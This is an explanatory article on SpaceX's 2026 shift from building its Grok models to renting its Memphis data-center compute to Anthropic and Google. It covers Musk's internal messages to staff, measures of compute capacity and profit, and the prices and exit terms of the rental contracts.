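# SpaceX's 2026 shift from building frontier AI models to renting computing power to rivals

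## How did SpaceX come to own AI data centers?

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, is an American company that launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, including two large data center sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II. xAI built them to develop and run its Grok family of AI models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent a large block of their computing power to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, and in June it signed a similar contract with Google. By the third quarter the AI business was bringing in more revenue than Starlink, and computing leases were a main reason, as Gerut reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

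### From xAI to a division of SpaceX

Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped found in 2015. xAI released the first Grok model in November 2023. A frontier model is one at or near the best general capability available at the time, and building one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Developers can rent compute from a cloud company or build their own data centers, and xAI did both.

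In 2024, xAI took over the shell of an existing factory in Memphis and had a first cluster of AI chips running there after 122 days. At Colossus II, whose buildings stand partly in Memphis and partly across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, the first cluster took 91 days. Both figures come from SpaceX's own prospectus for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which compares them with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. The comparison is somewhat generous to the company because the benchmark is for a project that starts from bare ground, while the Memphis figures count the days to a first cluster in an existing building. Still, the sites did come online quickly, and the prospectus makes it fairly clear that this was because xAI avoided two slow steps, putting up a building and waiting for a utility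 to connect it. At the start, almost all the electricity came from generators that the company installed on site.

In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. xAI uses posts on X to train Grok and offers Grok to users in the X app. SpaceX then bought the combined company, effective February 2, 2026, for $250 billion in stock, according to The Information.

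SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI as part of a plan to focus on data centers in orbit, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX argues that electricity supply on Earth cannot keep up with AI, whereas satellites could run chips on near-constant sunlight. Its prospectus said it expected to launch the first of these satellites in 2028 at the earliest. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) points to a more immediate motive, which is compatible with the first. xAI and X had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. Starlink's profits alone could not have covered xAI's losses, however. In 2025 the part of SpaceX that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion.

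Investors supplied the money. SpaceX filed confidentially for a listing on April 1. It sold shares to the public in June at $135 each (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026). On its August results call, SpaceX (2026) told investors that the record-breaking offering had brought in about $85.7 billion after costs and that it had spent roughly $15.8 billion on AI compute in the second quarter. At that rate, the entire proceeds would cover a little over five quarters of such spending.

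Because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, SpaceX restated its past accounts as though it had owned the other two all along. An AI loss for 2025 in SpaceX's books is therefore a loss that xAI and X made before the purchase. Musk's control of both sides of the deal also makes the $250 billion figure a less reliable measure of what xAI was worth.

xAI became SpaceXAI after the purchase. On October 4, 2026, Musk agreed on X to rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"; Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) notes that he gave no timetable. Chu, in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026), called it another identity change only months after the merger. SpaceX first reported the business as its "AI segment" and called it "Super Intelligence" in its third-quarter filing, according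 to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Under either name, the segment's revenue is not Grok's alone, because the segment also includes the data centers, the X network with its advertising and subscriptions, and Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX acquired later in 2026.

### What an AI data center consists of

Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Nvidia dominates the market for them. Each GPU has fast memory beside it to hold the numbers that make up the model. A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, so engineers spread it over many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. The network between the chips is nearly as important as the chips themselves, because expensive processors sit idle when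 it is slow.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The Memphis sites use direct-to-chip cooling, in which liquid runs through plates fixed to the processors. This lets the operator fit more processors into each rack than air cooling would. Colossus uses grid power when the utility can spare it, and otherwise relies on its own generation and on Megapacks, container-sized batteries made by Musk's car company Tesla. Colossus II can run entirely on a natural gas power plant that SpaceX built for it. By July 2026 the complex covered about 2 million square feet, with plans for it to eventually hold a million GPUs, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (2026).

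These chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model or improves it. In May 2026, for example, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Inference runs a finished model, as when Grok answers a question. It has required more computation since 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. A developer decides how much to train, but the amount of inference depends on how many people use the model, and Grok has had fewer paying users than its owner's chips could serve.

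Two kinds of company were already renting out chips on a large scale before SpaceX. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and rent out computing of every kind. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out AI chips. The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company* describes SpaceX as a new competitor to neoclouds.

### Why the size is in gigawatts

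Electricity is the usual measure for comparing data centers because every chip needs it and it is often the input in shortest supply. Counting chips works poorly because a new GPU does far more work than one from a few years earlier and also draws more power, and floor area is an even worse measure. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. One gigawatt running all year comes to about 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly one five-hundredth of the electricity the United States generated in 2025.

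SpaceX reports a figure that it calls nameplate compute draw. The calculation is simple:

nameplate compute draw = number of GPUs installed × power draw of each GPU

If a site held 100,000 GPUs and each drew 1.5 kilowatts with its supporting electronics, its nameplate figure would be 150 megawatts. Where a site has several types of chip, SpaceX adds up the figures for each type. The measure leaves out cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring, so a site running at full load draws more from its power plant than the nameplate figure. It also doesn't reflect utilization, the share of available compute doing useful work, so an idle GPU counts as much as a busy one.

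SpaceX's capacity on this measure grew as follows. The figures up to the end of 2025 include the period before SpaceX owned the sites. The year-end and March 2026 figures come from SpaceX's original listing document of May 2026, and the others come from its August call.

| Date | Nameplate capacity |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | none |
| End of 2024 | 0.3 gigawatts |
| Mid-2025 | 0.4 gigawatts |
| End of 2025 | 0.8 gigawatts |
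| End of March 2026 | 1.0 gigawatt |
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 gigawatts |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | over 2 gigawatts |

Capacity rose to three and a half times its earlier level in the year to June 2026, and most of the increase came before the first rental to Anthropic. Musk told investors in August that the total at the end of 2027 might be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5, an ambitious goal even compared with the growth shown in the table.

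### How the costs appear in the accounts

xAI and X's combined capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as GPUs and gas turbines, rose from $463 million in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was about 60 percent of all capital expenditure in SpaceX's restated accounts, well above the amount for rockets and satellites combined.

The company records that spending as a cost gradually, over the useful life of the asset it bought, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. If a company pays $40,000 for a GPU and expects to use it for five years, it books $8,000 of depreciation a year. But if better chips make the GPU worthless after three years, the company will have understated its costs in each of those years.

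Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including depreciation but not interest or tax. If it is negative, it is called an operating loss. In the first quarter of 2026, the last before the Anthropic contract, SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2,469 million, so its costs were about four times its revenue.

Companies also like to publish a more flattering number. EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (amortization is depreciation for assets one cannot touch, such as software), and "adjusted" means that the company has left out some further items of its own choosing. For its segments SpaceX leaves out pay in the form of shares, restructuring charges and write-downs of damaged or devalued assets. Its first-quarter figures for AI show the effect:

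| AI segment, first quarter of 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −2,469 |
| Add back depreciation and amortization | +1,493 |
| Add back share-based pay | +378 |
| Remove a restructuring credit | −11 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −609 |

Adjusted EBITDA removes three quarters of the loss, mostly by excluding depreciation. But depreciation is close to the central cost for a business whose main asset is a building full of chips that will need replacing within a few years. Such a business could report positive adjusted EBITDA and never earn back the price of the chips. Operating income is the better guide, though it depends on the company's guess about how long the chips will last.

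Opportunity cost is what an asset would have earned in its best alternative use, and it does not appear in the accounts. If a customer would pay $3 an hour for a GPU and the owner runs its own model on it instead, the owner gives up $3 an hour, regardless of the price of electricity or when it bought the chip. As long as xAI built its clusters only for Grok, nobody had to estimate this. Once Anthropic was paying for GPUs at the same sites, SpaceX could compare what a chip earned when rented out with what it earned running Grok.

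## What did Musk tell SpaceX staff, and how is it known?

On November 23, 2026, the New York Times reported that Musk had told his staff that SpaceX was behind Anthropic, OpenAI and other competitors in AI, and that it would get a better return from renting compute to competitors than from keeping all of it for Grok and its other products. The paper's reporters had seen some internal messages and spoken to anonymous people familiar with the matter.

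The most quoted detail, the name Musk gave to a group chat, dates from August, when SpaceX had already been renting compute to Anthropic for about three months. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) called the news a remarkable reversal, which makes it sound more recent than it is.

### Where each claim comes from

The fullest retelling of the Times report is 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the technology site IT Home on the portal known in English as Ifeng. It often gives the basis for a claim alongside the claim, but because it is a translation, it can't show Musk's exact words. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) has the longest English quotation. Some details changed in the retelling. For example, *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) describes SpaceX ending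 an "AI tutoring" programme in September, while the other accounts describe AI companions.

| Claim | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Musk briefly renamed a group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" | August | Internal messages that the Times saw |
| Musk warned that wasting GPUs could cost people their jobs | Around the same time | Probably the same messages |
| Musk told staff to care about revenue per GPU and not benchmark scores, and said that companies unable to pay for their chips go bankrupt or end up renting out compute | No date given | Three people familiar with the matter, and possibly a written message |
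| Musk made engineers justify their GPU use every week | After the June stock market listing | People familiar with the matter |
| Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI division, told staff that SpaceX trails Anthropic | November | A staff meeting; it is unclear who described it |
| Renting brings in far more revenue than Grok | November | Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar |
| Prices and terms of the rental contracts | May to November | Filings by SpaceX and Anthropic |

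The chat name is the most reliable of the claims about Musk, because it is in his own words and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The remark about revenue per GPU is slightly less certain. Ehsan prints it as a direct quotation, and it reads like something a person typed, but Faisal only paraphrases it and attributes it to the three anonymous people. Anonymous sources can have grievances, and there were many unhappy former employees. More than 50 researchers and engineers left between the merger in February and late May, and SpaceX laid off about 60 more in November when it cut most of the team behind its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

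Still, the central claim has a source besides the Times. Three months before the Times report, The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* described Musk telling a different group of employees much the same thing. SpaceX did not comment on the Times report, according to Ehsan, and Musk does not seem to have answered it directly. A few days later he said that Google wanted to rent more compute (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*), which neither confirmed nor denied what he had told his staff.

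### The messages to engineers

The group chat had hundreds of members, all from SpaceX's AI division. Musk posted figures there showing that the company trailed its competitors, although it is unclear from the accounts what the figures measured. He then briefly renamed the chat. He also warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind might lose their job, and called such waste a betrayal of the team.

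Musk's stated reason for the threat matters somewhat, and accounts of it differ. The headline of *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributes the threat to the billions that the two companies were paying for the same capacity. In the versions by 凤凰网 and Faisal, Musk complained that people were wasting chips while SpaceX was failing to compete. The first reason implies that engineers should give up any GPU that somebody else would pay more for, while the second implies that they should keep it and do something more useful for Grok with it. The second has better support, since two accounts of the message itself agree on it.

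Musk asked some engineers to post in the chat every week to show why they needed their GPUs. People familiar with the matter also described weekly meetings where he asked how the division was using its chips, and said he had become more interested in how to charge Grok users. 凤凰网 connects this with the stock market listing, after which SpaceX had to show outside shareholders that it could make money.

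Weekly justifications don't suit AI research well. Developing a model takes many trial runs, a good share of which lead nowhere, and an engineer can't promise that a given week's run will be useful. But xAI had previously been very relaxed about its chips, and in 2025 it used less than half of the compute at Colossus. Several executives suggested renting out the idle part to recover some of the cost, but Musk refused. He changed his mind only in April 2026, when Anthropic asked him about renting compute.

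### Revenue per GPU

In Ehsan's version, Musk told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". He added that a company that could not pay for its GPUs would either go bankrupt or "become a computer rental company", and he told them to get revenue moving.

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which developers compare their models. A high score shows that a model is capable, at least at that kind of task, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for it. Musk's preferred measure is about payment only:

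revenue per GPU = revenue from one use of the chips ÷ number of GPUs in that use

Suppose a company rents out 1,000 GPUs for $2 million a month and runs its own chatbot on another 1,000, which earns $1.5 million a month from subscribers. Renting brings in $2,000 per GPU each month, while the chatbot brings in $1,500. To match that, the chatbot team could find more paying users, raise the price, or serve the same users with 750 GPUs. Serving the same users with fewer GPUs is engineering work, which is one reason the measure makes some sense as an instruction to engineers.

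Measuring revenue per GPU discourages training, however, because a GPU that is training next year's model brings in nothing this year. A company can therefore improve its figure by training less. Ehsan notes that a rented chip earns cash every month while a chip that trains a lagging model may never earn anything, and concludes that renting is better by Musk's measure until Grok catches up. If SpaceX followed this rule literally, it would rent out all its chips until Grok caught up, but Grok could not catch up without chips to train on. SpaceX has not rented out all its chips, which suggests that Musk did not mean the rule literally, or at least did not apply it to training.

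Musk was also still interested in benchmarks. On August 21, in the same month as the chat name, he announced on X that Grok 4.6 had come first on CursorBench, a coding test that shares its name with the company SpaceX had just bought. Grok narrowly led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, by 70.8 percent to 70.5 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). Grok cost $2.81 per task and Fable cost $17.32. Grok could lead on one coding test and still be behind overall. But Musk's announcement is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark scores don't matter, unless they matter for customers and shareholders but not for staff.

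### Strategy or goad?

The chat name could be a literal statement of strategy, that Grok can't compete and so SpaceX will sell its compute. Or Musk may have wanted to provoke his engineers into working harder.

The wording suggests that Musk was goading his staff rather than announcing a strategy. People who have settled on a strategy don't usually announce it by making it the title of a group chat for a few hours or days, and "we can't compete" insults the people in the chat, whose job was to compete. The threat about wasted GPUs also fits this reading, as does the remark about bankruptcy, which treats becoming a rental company as one of two bad outcomes for a business that cannot pay for its chips. In October, Musk also publicly predicted "guppy-level death" for more than 200 neoclouds, which rent out computing power, saying that lenders were getting nervous about AI spending (Osmonbekov,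 2026, *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*). It would be odd for him to then set the same business as a goal for his own engineers.

SpaceX's actions, though, look a lot like a strategy. It held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, and by then Musk had fully embraced the rental business after his early reluctance, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. In November he told the Times's DealBook summit that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, which Faisal puts at about four and a half times what SpaceX had running at the end of October. Musk made that forecast at a business conference, so it is unlikely that he meant it to motivate engineers.

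Nicolls's remarks are a useful check on Musk's because he is less known for provocation. He told a staff meeting in November, more than once, that SpaceX was behind Anthropic. In a memo that month, he said the cuts to the image and video team were meant to match resources to the most important business priorities. He too had reasons to push his staff, so his remarks don't independently prove that Grok was behind, but they make it unlikely that Musk's assessment was only a passing mood.

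The two readings are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. SpaceX had begun renting out chips as a deliberate business months before the chat name, and Musk then used that business to shame the people working on Grok. If so, the messages are good evidence that he thought Grok was behind, but rather weak evidence of what he planned to do about it.

### What Musk said about Grok elsewhere

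His other statements mostly fit this. In March 2026 he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. After SpaceX's prospectus revealed the Anthropic contract in late May, people began to ask whether he was still serious about Grok. He replied on X, "I will never give up," but conceded in the same sentence that it remained to be seen whether his AI would be the best. *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes the post. He described the Anthropic deal as short-term and said SpaceX might need the capacity back. He also asked people to see where things stood in three years, pointing out that SpaceX had achieved nothing of note in its own first three.

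That is more guarded than the vow sounds on its own, because Musk promised to keep trying but did not claim to be winning. The description of the deal as short-term has proved the least accurate part, since SpaceX and Anthropic later signed and amended further agreements through October, with terms that can run into 2029.

Musk spoke to Cursor's staff in a video meeting in mid-August, on the day SpaceX announced that it had completed its $60 billion purchase of the company. He told them that the AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, citing the same report by The Information, adds that he contrasted the AI business with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called dominant in their markets, and said Grok desperately needed to catch up. He also praised Anthropic. The Information's account came from five anonymous insiders.

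The speech is the best evidence of what Musk wanted the August messages to achieve. In the same month, he told people he had just paid $60 billion for that their task was to help Grok catch up. He also said that SpaceX had to build the technology before other companies did because AI models would become too advanced for humans to control. If he believes this, he has a motive to keep developing Grok even if renting out computing power earns more.

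Musk's public optimism that month was partly about money. The design company ZURB quotes him as calling $100 billion in annual recurring revenue "not a question mark", apparently around the time of SpaceX's August results. His finance chief was more careful. Such revenue could come from either computing rentals or Grok, so the prediction doesn't contradict what Musk was telling engineers about Grok.

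### Revenue is not profit

Several accounts of the Times article report that Musk found renting more profitable than building Grok, but the words they quote from him are about revenue. Owens, the Morningstar analyst, also spoke about revenue. He said that SpaceX's rental revenue was far higher than Grok's, and that in the short term renting might bring in more than running its own AI products on the same servers, because Grok was not a leading model.

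The difference can be large. In the example above, renting earned $2,000 per GPU a month and the chatbot $1,500. If electricity, depreciation and other running costs came to $2,200 per GPU, renting would lose $200 and the chatbot $700. The chatbot would also have to cover the cost of its researchers and of training the model, which a company renting out its GPUs doesn't pay. Revenue per GPU is a reasonable guide to how to use chips a company already owns, provided the two uses cost about the same to run, but a poor guide to whether to buy more. SpaceX was still buying on a huge scale, with plans for another $74 billion of data centers in Arizona and Texas.

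Total revenue also doesn't show whether SpaceX should rent out its next chip or use it for Grok. Renting could bring in more than Grok simply because SpaceX had rented out more GPUs, which would be no reason to move chips from Grok to tenants. There would be a strong reason if Grok earned well on its busiest chips but had too few paying users to earn much on additional ones. Musk's remarks aren't enough to tell which was the case. That would require knowing how many GPUs went to each use and what each use earned and cost.

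SpaceX's shares rose 4.35 percent on the day of the report, but the whole market was rising and the bank Jefferies had just recommended the stock, so Ehsan reasonably draws no conclusion from the increase.

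## What do Anthropic and Google pay for, and how binding are the contracts?

Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX a monthly fee to use a set amount of computing equipment. The contracts can run into 2029 and are worth about $150 billion in total, but after an initial lock-in period either side can end them with 90 days' notice. If both customers gave notice as early as they could, SpaceX would collect about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, roughly a sixth of what remained on the contracts.

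SpaceX calls these contracts cloud services agreements. The customer uses GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and other components, while SpaceX owns the equipment and the site. The customer keeps ownership of its models. Virginia Business reported that Google's contract, for example, leaves Google with all rights in its content, AI models and data.

### Anthropic's first deal

SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic on May 3, 2026, and Anthropic announced the deal three days later. Anthropic would get all the capacity at the original Colossus site, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. That was close to a third of the compute SpaceX had at the end of March. The announcement did not include a price, a contract length or any exit terms.

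Anthropic was to get the chips within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It was so short of compute that it had limited customers' use of Claude, which frustrated them. On the day of the announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. The company had planned for tenfold growth.

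An 80-fold annual rate doesn't mean that usage grew 80-fold in three months. Growth compounds over the four quarters of a year, so the growth in one quarter is the fourth root of the annual figure:

actual growth in the quarter = 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0 times

planned growth in the quarter = 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times

After one quarter, Anthropic therefore had about 1.7 times the demand it had planned for. If both rates had held for a year, demand would have reached eight times the plan. New data centers commonly take about two years to build, so Anthropic needed one that was already running.

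SpaceX had spare capacity at Colossus because Grok had too few users to fill it. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February, but Axios reported that he was impressed after meeting its leaders shortly before the deal. Anthropic also expressed interest in several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit but did not commit to buying any.

SpaceX disclosed the price in its prospectus on May 20. By then Anthropic had extended the deal to Colossus II, according to a post by its co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, mentioned in Climateer Investing's *Meanwhile, Elsewhere In the Muskonomy* (2026). Under the terms, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Three years at the full rate would come to $45 billion, and Bloomberg's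 *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total slightly below that because of the reduced fee. SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 listed about 325,000 GPUs, so the extension added roughly 100,000.

SpaceX did not disclose the reduced fee, but its later accounts allow an estimate. They list a large customer only as Customer B, and Bloomberg identified that customer in October as Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of both companies' filings, puts Customer B's share of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue at 19.5 percent. That is about $1.5 billion. Two months at the full rate would have been $2.5 billion, so Anthropic seems to have paid about 60 percent of the full fee while the capacity was ramping up.

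Getting compute this quickly was expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The figure comes from the November 2 amendment to Anthropic's listing document, which *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX's revenue from Customer B in the same quarter was also about $5.0 billion, so most of the money very likely went to SpaceX.

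The effect on Anthropic's costs was large. It spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. It had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. But revenue grew 47 percent in the quarter, to $17.0 billion, and Anthropic could hardly have served all those customers without extra chips. It plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

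### Google's contract

On June 5, a week before its shares began trading, SpaceX signed a contract to provide Google with about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes the filing, which lists a fee of $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. Like Anthropic, Google got a reduced fee while the capacity ramped up, in its case through September. The 33 months at the full rate come to about $30.4 billion. Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic did under its original terms.

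SpaceX had to deliver Google's GPUs by September 30. If it missed the date, it had one more month, after which Google could either cancel immediately or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less. The summaries of Anthropic's contract that the two companies filed include no such clause. Google's deadline put most of the early risk on SpaceX. Anthropic and Grok were already using much of the existing capacity, so SpaceX probably had to buy and install new chips for Google months before the full fee began.

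Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), but said it would rent Nvidia's from SpaceX as short-term "bridge capacity" because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, was higher than it had expected. *Google will pay SpaceX $920M per month for compute* (2026) reports this explanation and adds that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had committed more than $180 billion to capital expenditure for the year. The SpaceX fee comes to about $11 billion a year, or 6 percent of that sum. The contract is a small addition to what Google was already building, but its chips would be available sooner.

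SpaceX's sites run on Nvidia GPUs, and Musk said on the August results call that the company would build only with Nvidia in future. The best explanation for Google's choice of chip is that it wanted capacity soon and SpaceX could offer only Nvidia. The contract is therefore not evidence that Google prefers Nvidia's chips to its own. Google was also selling a lot of capacity to others, including Anthropic, which left less for its own products.

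The contract runs for almost three years, but Google describes it as short-term, which fits the exit clause. From the end of December 2026, either side can give 90 days' notice, so Google could leave after paying the full fee for only six months. Musk said in late November that Google wanted to rent more, so Google had apparently not decided to leave by then.

Sources disagree about what Google pays. Ehsan, citing the New York Times, reports about $800 million a month, while 凤凰网 uses the $920 million in SpaceX's filing. Rounding can't explain the difference. The filing is the better source for the contract price, but it dates from June, and Google may have paid less in practice.

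The late-delivery clause may explain the lower figure. $800 million is 87 percent of the full fee, which corresponds to about 96,000 of the 110,000 GPUs. SpaceX may have delivered that many on time, and Google may have accepted them at a proportionally lower price. Alternatively, the Times figure could include a month when the reduced fee still applied. Neither company has confirmed either explanation. The calculations below use $920 million, and using the lower figure would change the result by only about half a billion dollars.

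### The contract from July

On its August results call, SpaceX said it had signed a contract for another $6.7 billion of cloud services revenue in the first few weeks of the third quarter. The revenue would arrive over six months, ramping up from October. The finance chief, Bret Johnsen, cited the contract as an example of increasingly good terms for SpaceX, but did not name the customer.

Anthropic is the most likely customer for the new contract. The contract runs for six months from October 2026, so it ends in March 2027, and Anthropic later disclosed an agreement with SpaceX that neither side can cancel until March 2027. Anthropic's total monthly fee also rose sharply between June and October, and the new contract, which averages $1.1 billion a month, would account for a large part of that increase, though not all of it. Google is less likely because its known contract dates from June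 and runs on a different schedule.

Still, this is an inference from dates and amounts. SpaceX was also in talks with Microsoft that summer, and it could have signed an unannounced customer. If so, the money would be in addition to what Anthropic and Google pay.

### Anthropic's larger total

When Anthropic filed on October 26 to list its shares, it disclosed that it could spend up to $120.5 billion under its agreements with SpaceX's AI division, over terms extending into 2029. It expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December 2026, after which it would pay about $3.1 billion a month, roughly two and a half times the fee in the June prospectus.

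By the third quarter Anthropic was paying more than it had agreed to in the spring. Customer B's payments averaged $1.68 billion a month, between the original $1.25 billion and the eventual $3.1 billion, which is consistent with SpaceX delivering additional chips during that period.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum that the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that if Anthropic paid $3.1 billion a month from December, it would reach that total between late July and early December 2029, depending on its earlier payments. If the agreements still ended in May 2029, the date SpaceX disclosed in June, at least $5.8 billion would remain unspent. Either the companies extended the agreements by some months or the maximum leaves room for more capacity.

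### When can each side leave?

Anthropic's agreements have included a 90-day notice clause from the start, but the date when either side can first use it has changed.

| Filing | Anthropic's full monthly fee | Earliest date for giving notice |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 20, 2026 | $1.25 billion | Any time |
| SpaceX, June 12, 2026 | $1.25 billion | After three months, around August 2026 |
| Anthropic, October 26, 2026 | about $3.1 billion | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

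The first two rows may describe the same terms, because the May filing could have left out the initial period. On May 28 Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice. That matches the June wording, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. He also said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

SpaceX also cited the right to leave in a reply to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. On May 29 the SEC had asked why SpaceX had not filed the Anthropic agreements in full. Companies must file even an ordinary commercial contract if their business depends substantially on it. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and because SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.

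This argument was reasonable in June, when other developers were short of compute and Anthropic had barely started paying, but it has weakened since. In the third quarter, Customer B supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, and the dates for leaving had moved into 2027. If that customer left, SpaceX could perhaps find another, but it would have to replace more than a third of its revenue. SpaceX did not file the agreements, so outsiders know their terms only from the two companies' summaries. In its third-quarter report, SpaceX does not name Anthropic and says only that such contracts typically last three years and can be ended with 90 days' notice.

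Google's terms are similar. Its contract is fixed until December 31, 2026, after which either side can end it with the same 90 days' notice, so it could not normally end before about the end of March 2027. Google could have left sooner only if SpaceX had missed the delivery deadline.

Either side can use any of these exits. Anthropic can stop paying after 90 days' notice, but SpaceX can also take the chips back on the same notice, which gives Anthropic little time to replace capacity that costs it $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX might use the clause if Grok needs the chips or another customer offers more, and the customers might use it if their own data centers are ready early or demand falls.

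### How much of the revenue is certain?

A customer that gives notice at the first chance still has to pay until the notice runs out:

firm payments = monthly fee × (months until it can give notice + 3 months of notice)

SpaceX (2026) reported a similar figure in its second-quarter results, $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its cloud services agreements. The company defines this as the value of the agreements that can't be canceled, including revenue it has already received. The full contracts with Anthropic and Google were worth about $75 billion at the time, so roughly 19 percent of their value couldn't be canceled.

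Cape Fear Advisors (2026) made an earlier, lower estimate in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. It calculated in June that the two contracts committed the customers to at most about $9 billion, assuming from the wording of the May filing that Anthropic could give notice at once. Adding the initial three months raises Anthropic's firm payments from less than $4 billion to between $6 billion and $7 billion. Google's six months at the full rate add $5.5 billion, for a total of about $12 billion. The reduced fees that Google owed before October could account for most of the gap between that total and SpaceX's $14.1 billion.

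The estimate for the current contracts uses the same method and counts only payments from December 1, 2026. Anthropic has not disclosed how its $3.1 billion is divided between the two agreements, so the table assumes an even split. It also assumes that the locked periods last until the end of January and the end of March.

| Contract | Monthly fee | Earliest end | Firm payments from December 1, 2026 |
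|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, locked until January 2027 | $1.55 billion | End of April 2027 | $7.8 billion |
| Anthropic, locked until March 2027 | $1.55 billion | End of June 2027 | $10.9 billion |
| Google, locked until December 31, 2026 | $0.92 billion | End of March 2027 | $3.7 billion |
| Total | $4.02 billion | | $22.3 billion |

The estimate depends partly on how Anthropic's fee is split between its two agreements. Its firm payments would be about $15.5 billion instead of $18.6 billion if nearly all of the fee came under the agreement that opens in January, and $21.7 billion if nearly all came under the other. If the locked periods end at the start of the two months, the total drops by about $3 billion. The estimate also assumes that SpaceX delivers everything in December as planned.

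Anthropic had probably paid between $10 billion and $13 billion of its $120.5 billion by the end of November, which leaves about $109 billion. Google had 31 months left at $920 million a month, or $28.5 billion. About 16 percent of the roughly $137 billion still to come was certain. SpaceX counts from the start of the contracts in its own figure, which makes the certain share closer to a quarter because it includes the money already paid.

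The guaranteed share is small mostly because the exit clause applies so early in contracts of about three years. It is the minimum SpaceX would receive, not a forecast, since a customer that still needs the chips has no reason to leave. The deal's reported value of $120.5 billion is the amount Anthropic may spend if it stays until 2029.

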